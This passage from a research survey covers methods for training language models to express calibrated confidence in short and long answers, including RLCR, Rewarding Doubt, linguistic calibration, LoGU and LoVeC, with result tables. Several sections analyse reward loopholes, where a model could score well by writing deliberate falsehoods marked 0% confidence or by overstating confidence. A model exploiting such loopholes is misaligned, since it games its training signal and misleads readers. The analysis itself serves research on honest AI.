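RLCR made the model's stated confidence match its actual accuracy much more closely, with little or no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Without the analysis, the HotpotQA model's calibration error was only 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the ordinary model to write an analysis reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

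Outside the training domain, a gap of 0.21 or 0.25 is still large. A user who accepts only answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.75 could easily end up with answers that are right only half the time. The confidences can also be inconsistent with one another. When the model gives several different answers to a question with one correct answer, its confidences in them should add up to no more than 1. They add up to about 1 on HotpotQA, but often to more than 1 on unfamiliar datasets.

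RLCR improved discrimination less than calibration. Its AUROC of 0.69 is about the same as in the simulation by Yona and colleagues, where refusing discarded half the correct answers, so using RLCR's confidences to decide when to refuse would still lose many correct answers.

The gains also vary by model. For Qwen3-8B, a newer model, calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.36 to 0.23, but the final AUROC was only 0.58. The model did better on other datasets, with a calibration error of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.71.

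An initial round of finetuning can unexpectedly lower accuracy. Damani and colleagues finetuned one maths model on 500 worked examples with better uncertainty analyses before starting RLCR. Its calibration improved, but its accuracy outside maths fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

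### Training only the confidence

A simpler way to keep a model from learning to give wrong answers is to leave its answers out of the training. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) did this a few months before RLCR appeared. The model answers the question, then states a confidence from 0 to 10, and the reward applies only to that number. Because the model can't swap its answer for a worse one, the log score is safe to use, with a limit on how close the confidence can get to 0 or 1.

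Training Llama-3-8B to state a confidence, with correctness as the target, cut its calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. Measuring the original model's consistency by repeated sampling gave a calibration error of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.82 on the same questions. Training on correctness therefore taught the model something about its errors that its consistency didn't show. The trained model also writes only one extra number per question, instead of the many extra answers that repeated sampling needs.

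Much of that advantage may depend on familiar questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the same model's AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66 and its calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On everyday common-sense questions, the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but calibration didn't improve.

Damani and colleagues tested a similar approach. They took a model that had already gone through ordinary reinforcement learning and trained only its analysis and confidence. On HotpotQA, the model kept its accuracy, but its AUROC was 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that the earlier training was a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answers help each other. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

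### Later versions of the reward

RLCR's reward is closely related to the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, in which a user sets a threshold *t* and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, rescaled that rule so that a correct answer always scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 2*t* − 1, which keeps the break-even point the same. A model that states a confidence *q* in effect answers every user whose threshold is below *q* and refuses the rest. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score is 2*q* − *q*² for a correct answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. This is the same as RLCR's reward, so training with RLCR is like training for a user whose threshold could be anywhere in that range.

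Wu and colleagues first put the threshold in the prompt and rewarded the model according to it. The threshold had little effect on the model, which refused too often even at a threshold of zero, where a refusal can never score higher than a guess. Having the model state a confidence and applying the threshold afterwards worked much better.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on maths this way and measured how much its ratio of right to wrong answers improved when it could refuse, averaged over all thresholds. On hard competition problems the gain was 0.806 on a log scale, against 0.207 for GPT-5. Each gain is relative to the model's own results when it answers everything, so the small model didn't necessarily give more correct answers. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the small model's calibration error was similar to those of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, although it answered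 far fewer questions correctly.

Training a model directly to choose between answering and refusing, based on a confidence target in the prompt, may still be workable. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for this, which would suit software that needs a decision rather than a numerical confidence.

All strictly proper scoring rules favour the same confidence, but they differ in how much they punish a number that is too high or too low. Tan and colleagues designed a range of rewards that punish one of these errors more than the other, and the trained models mostly erred in the intended direction. A developer could use this to make a medical model err towards doubt. However, a reward can reduce accuracy in training even if it gives the model no incentive to fail. The reward that most strongly favoured doubt cut Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on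 the easier problems in the difficult maths set from 53% to 33%.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which studies agents that use tools, points out that RLCR gives the same reward to a correct answer and a wrong answer if both are stated with 0% confidence. The paper's alternative reward is at least 1 for any correct answer and at most 0 for any wrong one, so a badly judged confidence can't cancel the benefit of being right.

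A better reward can't help much if the model never writes the right confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this kind of training learns only from the confidences a model happens to write. If the model almost always writes "95%", training rarely shows what reward "40%" would have received. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer, which gives the training more to learn from. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) drops the written number and reads the confidence from the model through a component that training can adjust directly. For readers to benefit, an application would then have to display that number beside the answer.

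## Training long answers that state how likely their claims are

RLCR can compare a stated confidence with the outcome because a short answer is either right or wrong. A biography or a clinical note contains many claims, so it has no single outcome to compare with. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, avoided this problem by scoring the predictions a reader makes after reading the text. They introduced the approach with Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model that is now very old.

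### Calibration judged by a reader

Suppose a doctor asks a model for a clinical note about a patient and later has to choose a treatment. The choice depends on which condition the patient has, a question the doctor never asked the model. Band and colleagues call this question *x*, the note *z* and the doctor's forecast after reading the note *f*(*x*, *z*). If the note suggests that Condition B is more likely, the forecast might be 20% for Condition A and 80% for Condition B.

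A model is linguistically calibrated for a reader if the forecasts that reader makes from its text are calibrated. The simplest version of the definition requires this only for the answer the reader thinks most likely. A word like "probably" has no fixed value under this definition, because its value depends on how the reader interprets it. The same text can therefore be calibrated for one reader and overconfident for another.

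This kind of calibration lets readers decide when to go without an answer. Each reader can set a confidence threshold based on how bad an error would be, as in the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues. Band and colleagues show that, when forecasts are calibrated, no other threshold gives that reader a lower average loss. The reader can also calculate the expected loss in advance.

### Learning to hedge from repeated samples

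Llama 2 7B doesn't normally write paragraphs full of probabilities, so Band and colleagues first had to give it examples. They took 10,000 TriviaQA questions and had another language model turn each into an open-ended request, for example for a paragraph on the well-known novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel on board ship. They then built the training examples by a method they call summary distillation:

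1. Sample eight paragraphs from Llama 2 7B in response to each request.
2. Have Claude 2 merge them into one paragraph, with the confidence in each claim set by how often it recurs. If 90% of the samples name the band Alt-J and 5% name Blur, the summary gives Alt-J about 90%.
3. Finetune Llama 2 7B on the requests and summaries, so that it writes a hedged paragraph in one go.

The confidence in these summaries is intrinsic confidence, so a mistake that recurs in every sample will look certain. Summary distillation can't correct such mistakes because it doesn't use the true answers. Meyer and colleagues drew three further answers to each of their trivia questions. All three repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. Agreement between samples was also the weakest confidence signal they tested.

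### Rewarding the reader's forecast

The next stage, reinforcement learning, does use the true answers. For each of 40,000 further TriviaQA questions, the model writes a paragraph and a reader forecasts the answer from it. The reward is a proper scoring rule, the natural logarithm of the probability that the reader's forecast gives to the true answer.

If the patient has an 80% chance of having Condition B, a note that leads the doctor to estimate 80% scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50 on average, while one that leads to an even split scores −0.69. A note that leaves the doctor certain of Condition B scores about −1.84 on average, even though the implementation limits the penalty by treating a probability of zero as 0.0001.

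Collecting forecasts from people, or even from Claude, at every training step would be too expensive, so Band and colleagues trained a surrogate reader to imitate Claude's forecasts. It consists of two smaller models. One lists every answer the paragraph offers to the question, and the other estimates the probability the paragraph assigns to each. Unlisted answers get a probability of zero.

Because the surrogate judges each answer separately, its probabilities need not add up to 1. A note that somehow convinced it that both conditions were 100% likely would earn ln 1 = 0 whichever was true, which beats the honest −0.50. The researchers close this gap with a penalty:

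reward = ln *f*(*x*, *z*)<sub>true answer</sub> − *λ* × |1 − sum of all the probabilities|

With *λ* set to 5, as in the experiments, the note with two certainties scores −5. In theory, any *λ* above 1 is enough, because inflating all the probabilities by a factor *Z* raises the logarithm by ln *Z*, which is always less than *Z* − 1.

The reward also avoids a loophole in the log penalty for short answers, where a deliberately wrong answer marked 0% could score better than an honest attempt. Here the logarithm is taken of the probability given to the true answer. Writing that Condition C has a 0% chance adds nothing to the probability of the true condition, so it earns nothing. A note that mentions only Condition C leaves the true condition at zero and gets the lowest possible logarithm, about −9.2. Answering "I don't know" gets the same value, so this training discourages refusal.

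The reward still favours honest confidence only if the model can name the other plausible answers. Suppose it is 60% sure of one diagnosis and has no idea what else it could be. If that diagnosis is wrong, the true one gets zero whatever confidence the note states. The model can therefore raise its reward only by giving the named diagnosis a higher probability, so "100%" scores better than "60%".

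*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) uses a reward that avoids this problem. It trains a model to list several answers, each with its own confidence, and applies RLCR's Brier penalty to each confidence. For questions with one correct answer, the confidences are allowed to add up to less than 1. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct therefore gets the smallest expected penalty when the model states 60% confidence, even if the other 40% belongs to answers the model can't name.

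### What the training achieved

Band and colleagues compared their model with Factuality RL, a version of Llama 2 7B rewarded for giving the correct answer without hedging. Both models were trained only on TriviaQA questions, then tested on trivia, *Jeopardy!* questions, science exam questions (SciQ), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and biographies of 500 people. Claude acted as the reader in every test except one, which used people. Each table cell gives accuracy followed by calibration error.

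| Test | Factuality RL | Finetuned on summaries | With reinforcement learning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
| *Jeopardy!* | 64.1%, 0.359 | 62.5%, 0.162 | 65.7%, 0.088 |
| SciQ | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
| BioASQ | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
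| Biographies, per claim | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

The paragraphs that stated confidence were at least as accurate as those that didn't on every test. The gap in calibration is less impressive than it looks, because Factuality RL states no confidence. With Claude as the reader, the researchers counted every Factuality RL answer as 100% confident, so its calibration error is its error rate. A model that wrote "63%" beside every TriviaQA answer would have had a calibration error close to zero. Band and colleagues' plots show that their model uses a wide range of confidences, and that its more confident answers on TriviaQA are more often right. But the researchers don't report AUROC, so it is hard to say how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones.

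A stronger baseline samples eight paragraphs when the question is asked and has Claude summarise them. Its calibration error was 0.112 on TriviaQA and 0.295 on SciQ. The trained model did about as well on TriviaQA and better on SciQ, while writing only one paragraph. Its calibration was also close to that of GPT-4, a much stronger model, which had an error of 0.119 on TriviaQA and got 80% of the questions right when prompted with eight example summaries. Simply asking GPT-4 to include probabilities barely reduced its error, from 0.220 to 0.212.

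Calibration was much worse on unfamiliar material. On BioASQ, the calibration error of 0.342 almost certainly reflects overconfidence, because an accuracy of 39% leaves little room for underconfidence that large.

Some of the published paragraphs contain correct information that an unhedged answer leaves out. Asked what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, Factuality RL named the Maxim machine gun, which is wrong. The hedged paragraph also put the Maxim gun first, at 50%, but gave the silencer, the right answer, 25%. The accuracy figures don't reflect this because they count only the most likely answer. Hedging can also add unnecessary doubt. Factuality RL correctly named HEXA as the gene most often mutated in Tay-Sachs disease, while the hedged paragraph gave HEXA 70% and a wrong gene 30%.

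Band and colleagues didn't train any baseline to refuse, so the most important comparison for replacing refusals is missing. Such a model would also have scored badly, because they counted a paragraph that offers no answer as a wrong answer given with 100% confidence, even though a reader would usually find a missing answer less harmful.

### What the human readers did

For the human test, crowdworkers read paragraphs from all three models on 1,008 TriviaQA questions. After reading each paragraph, they reported how confident they were in its top answer, based on the text, and whether that answer was correct. They could see the true answer, and were told to take the text literally and ignore what they already knew.

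The results therefore show that people can tell from the text how confident it is in its claims, but not that they make better decisions as a result. A real doctor would combine the note with other knowledge and might discount or overlook a hedge. The readers were also unusually careful. Band and colleagues chose 15 of 117 candidates using tests with clear-cut examples, then dropped five whose answers had stopped agreeing with Claude's. Even so, the correlation between human and simulated confidence was only 0.63 for the final model's paragraphs, compared with 0.89 between human readers.

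### Where the confidence goes wrong in a biography

The biographies are the only test that checks every claim. They are also furthest from the training task, in which the reward for each paragraph depended on one question. For example, the reward for a paragraph about the boy in the apple barrel depends on the probability it gives *Treasure Island*, not on what else it says about the plot. The model has to learn how confident to be in those other claims from the summaries and the one scored answer.

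The model's published biography of Rory Byrne, a Formula One car designer, shows how this can fail. It assigns 75% confidence to the claim that he was a chief designer for teams "like Ferrari and McLaren", and lists Ireland and Scotland as possible birthplaces, though he is South African. It assigns 90% confidence to the claim that he has won several design awards, "including the prestigious Loeb Award". He never won such an award, and the best-known prize of that name is for business journalism. A reader who trusted the percentages would rely on the invented award more than on his real job at Ferrari.

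Part of the problem is that one percentage covers two claims. 90% may well be right for the claim that Byrne has won design awards, but not for the name of a particular award. The scale is also coarse. All eight percentages in the three biographies that Band and colleagues print, including Byrne's, are 50%, 75% or 90%.

Band and colleagues attribute the hedged biographies' higher accuracy to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. Factuality RL's biography of Byrne gives a year of birth and dates for his moves between teams, while the hedged one gives no dates and ends with a claim, stated as certain, that he had a "profound impact" on the sport. Because the score is the share of claims that are true, and doesn't measure how much correct information the reader gets, a model can raise it by giving less information. GPT-4, when asked to include probabilities, still did better on both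 accuracy and calibration, with 76% of its claims correct and a calibration error of 0.21.

### Later work on newer models

Later researchers have mostly changed the method rather than repeating it on stronger models. The closest thing to a replication had a negative result and covers only summary distillation. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) finetuned Qwen3 8B on 10,000 summaries of its own sampled answers. To test a summary, they hid a word in a fresh answer from the model and had a second model guess it, once using the summary and once using 50 sampled answers. The more similar the two sets of guesses, the better the summary reflects what the model might have said.

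Finetuning on Natural Questions improved this score, where lower is better, from 93 to 87 on the training questions but only from 94 to 93 on new ones. On TriviaQA, the score for new questions worsened from 95 to 98. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the model memorised individual summaries without learning to describe its own uncertainty. Sampling ten answers when the question arrives and then summarising them did work, but took more than twice as long as answering directly.

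Kirchhof and colleagues' result seems to conflict with that of Band and colleagues, whose finetuned model was much better calibrated on new questions. But the two groups measured different things. Calibration is an average over many questions, so a model can improve it by learning roughly how much to hedge. Kirchhof and colleagues tested whether each summary listed the right alternatives with the right weights. They also used short questions and left out the reinforcement stage that rewards true answers. Their result still suggests that finetuning on summaries may teach a model the style of hedging better than what to hedge.

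Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, address the problem of scoring only one answer per paragraph. Their model writes a list of atomic claims with a confidence for each, and an automatic fact-checker compares every claim with search results. At first they used a single reward for correct claims and honest confidence:

reward = sum over claims of [*z* + 1 − (*z* − *p*)² − *ε*]

Here *z* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, *p* is the stated confidence, and *ε* is a fixed deduction per claim. With *ε* at 0.6, their usual setting, a false claim marked 0% earns 0.4, so the formula rewards padding an answer with such claims, which would not affect Band and colleagues' reward.

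In practice the model failed in the opposite direction, coming to state confidence above 0.9 for about 95% of its claims. As training made more of the claims true, stating high confidence for all of them became nearly correct. The reinforcement method also compared whole responses containing different claims, so differences in how many claims were true obscured differences in how honestly the model stated its confidence.

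Liu and Wang then trained the two skills separately. They built pairs of responses that made the same claims, one with better confidences than the other, and used preference optimisation to train the model to favour that one. Afterwards they rewarded true claims, without letting that reward change how the model states confidence. On FactBench, a set of long-answer questions, Llama 3.1 8B trained this way had an AUROC of 0.667 and an accuracy of 84.4%, compared with 0.621 and 83.9% for the best version trained with a joint reward.

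On biographies, the share of true claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%. The written confidences were no better there than those calculated from the original model's word probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.676 against 0.691 and a calibration error of 0.189 against 0.124. With an AUROC below 0.7, deleting every claim under a strict confidence threshold would remove many true ones, just as refusing removes many correct short answers.

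Retrieved documents are another source of overconfidence. In *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024) found that giving Llama 3.1 8B a relevant document made its answers more accurate but its stated confidence less well calibrated. They kept Band and colleagues' idea of judging a text by the reader's decisions, but dropped the reinforcement learning, which they considered unstable. Before the model writes anything, a separate predictor estimates how likely a simulated user is to decide correctly with the help of a given document. The system can then choose the most helpful document and show the estimate beside the answer. They report better accuracy and calibration than earlier methods, but the reader gets only one confidence estimate for the whole text and can't tell which claims are doubtful.

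Researchers also disagree on whether long answers should express confidence in words or numbers. *LoVeC* (2025) argues for a numerical score with each statement, because software can read it and apply a threshold. Band and colleagues' model mixes the two, though they acknowledge that many of its hedges are plain percentages, which are hard to misread. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) keeps to words but treats a phrase such as "fairly likely" as the range of probabilities readers might take it to mean. Its method rewrites a finished answer so that the wording fits a separate estimate of confidence, which avoids retraining the model.

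## Marking the doubtful claims in a long answer

A long answer usually mixes claims the model is sure of with claims it isn't, so the model can mark only the doubtful ones. Suppose it is writing a biography of a little-known composer and doubts only his date of birth. It could write "I'm not sure when he was born" instead of giving the date. It could state the date as usual and list it at the end among the claims to check. Or it could state the date and put a confidence score after the sentence, such as 6 out of 10.

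Replacing the date is a small refusal, because it withholds a date that had a 60% chance of being right in order to spare the reader a possible error. A list or a score keeps the date, but someone may copy it without the warning.

### Replacing the claim

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, trained two small open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to replace doubtful claims. They built the training examples from each model's own answers, with GPT-4o doing the editing:

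1. Split an answer into atomic claims and check each against passages from Wikipedia or a Google search.
2. Rewrite false claims as admissions of doubt, so that a wrong date of birth becomes "I am not sure when she was born", and leave the correct claims alone.
3. Join the claims into a fluent text, which becomes the preferred version of the answer.
4. Make a bad version by doing the reverse, expressing doubt about correct claims and stating the false ones flatly.

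Training then has two stages. The first finetunes the model on the preferred versions so that it expresses doubt, which it rarely does by default. The second uses preference optimisation to teach it which claims to mark as doubtful, by ranking the preferred version above the original answer and the original above the bad version.

To keep the text readable, Yang and colleagues aimed to mark 20% of the claims, or one for every four correct claims. The preferred version omits any false claims beyond that limit. Mistral-7B's biographies contain 17.7 correct and 27.9 wrong claims on average. For biographies, the method therefore teaches the model to omit wrong claims more than to mark them, since a typical preferred version would mark about four and omit more than twenty.

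The labels also depend on whether a claim was wrong, not on whether the model was unsure of it. As in R-Tuning, each label is based on a single attempt, so a date that the model gets right 60% of the time will stay in some examples and be replaced by "I am not sure" in others.

Some of the doubt in the training data is mistaken. One preferred biography that Yang and colleagues print questions whether the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz contributed to physics and diplomacy, though he worked in both. It also credits him with developing calculus, then questions whether he invented "the Leibniz calculus".

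### What replacement costs

The table shows the average number of claims in Mistral-7B's answers before and after both stages of training. WildHallu's questions are about people and things that came up in real chatbot conversations, and LongFact's cover 38 topics. A mark counts as accurate if it concerns a specific detail that the model gets wrong when asked about it directly.

| Test | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Marks added | Accurate marks |
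|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 6.3 | 80.7% |
| WildHallu | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.3 → 3.5 | 4.5 | 61.8% |
| LongFact | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.6 → 2.1 | 5.4 | 54.6% |

On biographies this is worthwhile for most readers, because it removes about four wrong claims for each correct one. On LongFact it removes 6.6 correct claims and 2.5 wrong ones, or 23% of the correct claims and 54% of the errors. This is close to the simulation by Yona and colleagues, where removing 54% of the errors also removes about 24% of the correct answers.

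Yang and colleagues nevertheless write that their method keeps answers comprehensive. They base this on the length of the answers and the total number of claims, which includes admissions of doubt. LongFact answers are almost as long as before, but an admission of doubt takes up about as much room as the fact it replaces.

These counts are reported only for Mistral-7B, but those for Llama3-8B can be calculated from its accuracy and number of errors, and its loss of correct claims is larger. On LongFact, Llama3-8B's correct claims fell from about 44 to 25 per answer, while its wrong ones fell from 7.5 to 2.4.

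Asking the untrained Mistral-7B to express uncertainty isn't a better option. On LongFact, this left 1.9 wrong claims per answer, slightly fewer than after training, but by the same calculation it left only about 14 correct ones. On biographies, it left 22 wrong claims.

The share of accurate marks is hard to compare across tests because it depends on how often the model is wrong. About 61% of Mistral-7B's original claims in biographies were wrong, so even random marks would often have landed on something it didn't know. On LongFact only 14% were wrong, so 54.6% accuracy is a sign that the marks were fairly well placed. Because errors are rare there, even well-placed marks often fall on details the model knows. The other inaccurate marks are too vague to help, such as "I have no detailed information about her early life".

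The model may mark doubtful claims accurately partly because it has learned which kinds of claim are risky, rather than what it doesn't know itself. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on examples built from Mistral-7B's answers, 69.2% of its unmarked claims in biographies were correct and 68.1% of its marks were accurate, compared with 71.4% and 70.9% when it learned from its own answers. Dates, which are easy to get wrong, account for 39% of Llama3-8B's expressions of doubt in biographies.

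The method carries over to questions unlike those in training. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, Mistral-7B's wrong claims fell from 4.0 to 1.6 per answer, while its correct claims fell from about 10 to 8.

A mark of doubt can itself be wrong. When asked about Aegon the Conqueror, a king in George R. R. Martin's fantasy novels, the original model named the wrong parents. The trained model wrote that "The identity of his parents remains uncertain." This is also a confident error, because Martin has named them and the sentence presents the model's ignorance as something nobody knows. The instructions to GPT-4o encourage this kind of error, since their sample phrases include "There is no information about" alongside "I am not sure".

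### How people rated the marks

Three raters with computer science degrees scored Mistral-7B's answers to 100 questions from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and fluency. They rated the answers most helpful when the training data aimed to mark 20% of claims as doubtful, ahead of the original answers and those from a model asked to express uncertainty. They rated the answers with the 20% target slightly less fluent than the originals. Both ratings dropped noticeably when the target was 60%.

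The raters said that a good mark can show the reader that something important is missing from the answer, such as a date of birth. The reader then knows what to look up, which is an advantage over leaving the claim out.

But unlike normal readers, the raters saw coloured highlighting that showed which claims were correct, wrong or uncertain. They were instructed to judge helpfulness by the balance of the three, and were told that uncertainty is generally better than incorrect information on critical points. The ratings support using marks sparingly, but they don't show that a reader who isn't shown the errors would prefer the marked answer or make better use of it.

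### Listing the claims at the end

A model can also learn to write its answer as usual and then list the claims it doubts. The answer keeps all its content, and in tests, answers with such lists stayed about as helpful as before.

The lists were poor at picking out errors, however. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of false claims listed and the share of true claims left off, was only about 50 to 55%, and listing claims at random would score 50%. A reader who checked only the listed claims would find few more errors than one who checked the same number at random.

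The model's training was only part of the problem, because even the best possible cutoff on the signal used to decide which claims belonged in the training lists reached only about 62%. That signal, claim-conditioned probability, estimates how likely the model was to write something with a different meaning in place of the important words in a claim. It takes little compute because it needs no extra answers from the model.

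Better signals exist, but they take more compute. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) compared several on biographies written by a range of models. Claim-conditioned probability had an average AUROC of 0.65, while counting how many other sampled answers support the claim reached 0.83. A list of doubtful claims based on agreement between samples might therefore be much more useful, at least as training data, though the trained model would still have to learn to predict that agreement in one pass.

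Agreement between sampled answers can also be misleading when the answers are long. Fan and colleagues describe a biography in which the model gets a person's profession wrong and then invents a career to match. Other sampled biographies repeat much the same false account, so the details look well supported. When the researchers asked about the profession separately, the model's answers varied.

Their method turns each claim into up to three short questions, puts them to the model separately from the biography, and measures how far the answers contradict what the biography had already claimed. A contradiction also lowers trust in later claims, because a model tends to build on its own mistakes. By this measure, GPT-4o's claims in biographies agreed with its separate answers 93% of the time, and Mistral's 68%. On LongFact, which covers better-known subjects, the figures were 97% and 91%.

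### Scoring each sentence

*LoVeC* describes a model that ends each sentence with a score from 0 to 10 for how likely the sentence is to be correct. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on WildHallu. They first finetuned the models on sentences with scores from a fact-checker, to teach them the format, and then used reinforcement learning or preference optimisation.

With both scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the confidence part of the reward is

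*λ* × average over sentences of [1 + (*f* ln *c* + (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *c*)) / *R*]

Here *c* is the model's score for a sentence, *f* is the fact-checker's, and *λ* and *R* are constants that set the scale. For any sentence, the model does best by making *c* equal to *f*.

This formula has the same loophole as the log penalty for short answers. A true sentence scored 10 and a false one scored 0 both earn the maximum, while a half-true sentence honestly scored 5 earns less. A model rewarded only for accurate confidence scores could therefore fill a biography with obvious falsehoods and score them all 0.

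The researchers add a small bonus for correct sentences and a large penalty for a missing or invalid score. In their published code, a fully correct sentence that the model scores 10 now gets 33.1 points, more than the 31.6 for a completely false one that it scores 0. But a sentence that both the fact-checker and the model rate 9 out of 10 gets only 30.8, so the model would still get more points for an obvious falsehood than for a sentence with one small mistake.

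The bonus alone therefore can't explain why the model's answers stayed accurate. Training also penalises the model for drifting far from its starting point, which discourages a sudden switch to nonsense. Whatever the reason, the researchers found no sign of the loophole in practice. On WildHallu, the average fact-check score went from 0.72 to 0.73 and the average length from 134 words to 131. They also checked 100 answers and found no repetition or copied text.

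Preference optimisation more directly avoids rewarding the model for writing falsehoods. Each training pair contains the same sentences, once with the fact-checker's scores and once with random wrong scores, so training rewards only the choice of scores. Liu and Wang later used the same kind of pair for individual claims.

### How good the scores are

For Llama-3-8B, the table compares these methods with LUQ, which samples further answers and checks how well they agree. Each cell gives the calibration error, then the rank correlation between confidence and the fact-checker's scores. The correlation is 1 if confidence ranks the sentences in the same order as the scores, and 0 if the two are unrelated. For PopQA, the model writes a paragraph about each subject instead of a short answer.

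| Test | LUQ | Finetuning only | Reinforcement learning | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHallu | 0.215, 0.57 | 0.151, 0.59 | 0.082, 0.63 | 0.054, 0.62 |
| Biographies | 0.295, 0.64 | 0.261, 0.59 | 0.111, 0.69 | 0.061, 0.67 |
| PopQA | 0.232, 0.63 | 0.278, 0.53 | 0.051, 0.63 | 0.040, 0.63 |

Calibration improved a great deal, even on the two tests not used in training. The ordering improved only a little over LUQ, and hardly at all on PopQA. The main practical gain is speed. Scoring the answers to 792 questions took about a twentieth of the time LUQ needed, because the model writes the scores while answering instead of generating extra answers.

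Sampling still provides information that the written scores lack. Averaging LUQ's sampling-based confidence with the written score from preference optimisation raised the correlation on biographies from 0.67 to 0.73, but it also tripled the calibration error to 0.18.

The untrained model was well calibrated but discriminated very poorly. When each method scored the same fixed WildHallu text, plain prompting had a calibration error of only 0.060 but a correlation of 0.09.

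Finetuning alone also failed to teach the model that the scores form a scale. For one false sentence, the finetuned model's most likely score was 0 and its next most likely was 10. After reinforcement learning, its most likely score for the same sentence was 2, followed by 3 and 4.

On short TriviaQA questions, the AUROC was 0.69 with reinforcement learning and 0.71 with preference optimisation. *Rewarding Doubt* reached 0.86 with the same base model, but it trained on TriviaQA itself and used about thirty times as many examples.

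### What a scored answer looks like

One published example is a paragraph about stiff person syndrome, a rare disease that causes muscle spasms. The model gives most of the correct sentences a score of 8 or 9. It gives 4 to the false claim that a lack of dopamine causes the disease, and 2 to the false claim that doctors commonly treat it with antibiotics. Readers who check the scores would know to distrust both claims, but the rest would think antibiotics are a common treatment. A model trained to replace doubtful claims might have left out the claim about antibiotics.

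The opposite failure appears in an example about *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the 1993 case in which the US Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for screening scientific evidence. The model falsely writes that this job went to a panel of scientific advisers and gives the sentence a score of 8. A few sentences later, it correctly calls the judge the "gatekeeper" and gives that a 10. The researchers present the example to show that low scores fall on false statements. The low scores in it do, but this false statement got a high one.

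A sentence's score can cover two claims, like the percentages in Rory Byrne's biography. A 5 for "He was born in Graz on 12 March 1874" could mean that one claim is probably right and the other wrong, or that both are uncertain. The researchers scored sentences because splitting the text into atomic claims takes extra work and makes it harder to read. *U-Lens* (2026) explores an interface to help people manage the uncertainty in long answers.

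### Deleting some claims and scoring the rest

In Liu and Wang's system, the model first lists its claims with a confidence for each. The system drops the claims whose confidence is below a threshold, writes the answer from the rest and shows the confidence beside each one. A developer can change the threshold without retraining the model. The composer's birthplace and date would get separate scores.

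The last stage of their training also sets a threshold of its own. With *z* equal to 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, the model earns

sum over claims of (*z* − *ε*)

If a claim has a probability *p* of being true, including it adds *p* − *ε* to the score on average, so it is worth including only when *p* is above *ε*. At Liu and Wang's usual setting of *ε* = 0.6, a true claim adds 0.4 and a false one subtracts 0.6. This is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 0.6, applied to each claim. At *ε* = 1.0, even a true claim adds nothing, and Liu and Wang found that this setting made the model too cautious and reduced the share of the expected facts that its answers covered.

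At the better settings, they report higher accuracy than the original model without losing much coverage. The approach also worked on Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. On FactBench, the share of true claims rose from 53% to 80% and the AUROC from 0.51 to 0.66.

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a method that rates the reliability of each reasoning step and leaves unreliable content out of the answer instead of marking it.

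### Whether newer models need the training

A current model may be able to score its confidence in each claim without special training. Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash for five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim. Wikipedia supported 83 of the 100 claims, contradicted five and didn't settle the other 12. The average confidence was 0.92 for the supported claims and 0.83 for the contradicted ones, and the AUROC was 0.88. One of the five contradicted claims had a confidence of at least 0.90. With only five errors, these figures could easily change in a larger test.

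For the training methods, the fact-checking in this test matters more than the scores. Claude Sonnet 5 initially labelled 20 claims as contradicted, but the researchers checked those labels by hand and found that 15 were wrong. LoGU and LoVeC both learn from automatic labels. For LoVeC, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.88 with those of two people who rechecked 312 sentences, so its labels were good when the models made many mistakes. With a model that is nearly always right, a much larger share of the claims labelled false may be true. Training on those labels would teach the model to mark correct claims as doubtful.

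## Answering in part: leaving out, stopping early or being less specific

A model can give a partial answer instead of marking a claim as doubtful. It can leave the claim out, stop before the step where it would probably go wrong, or replace the claim with a vaguer one that it is sure of.

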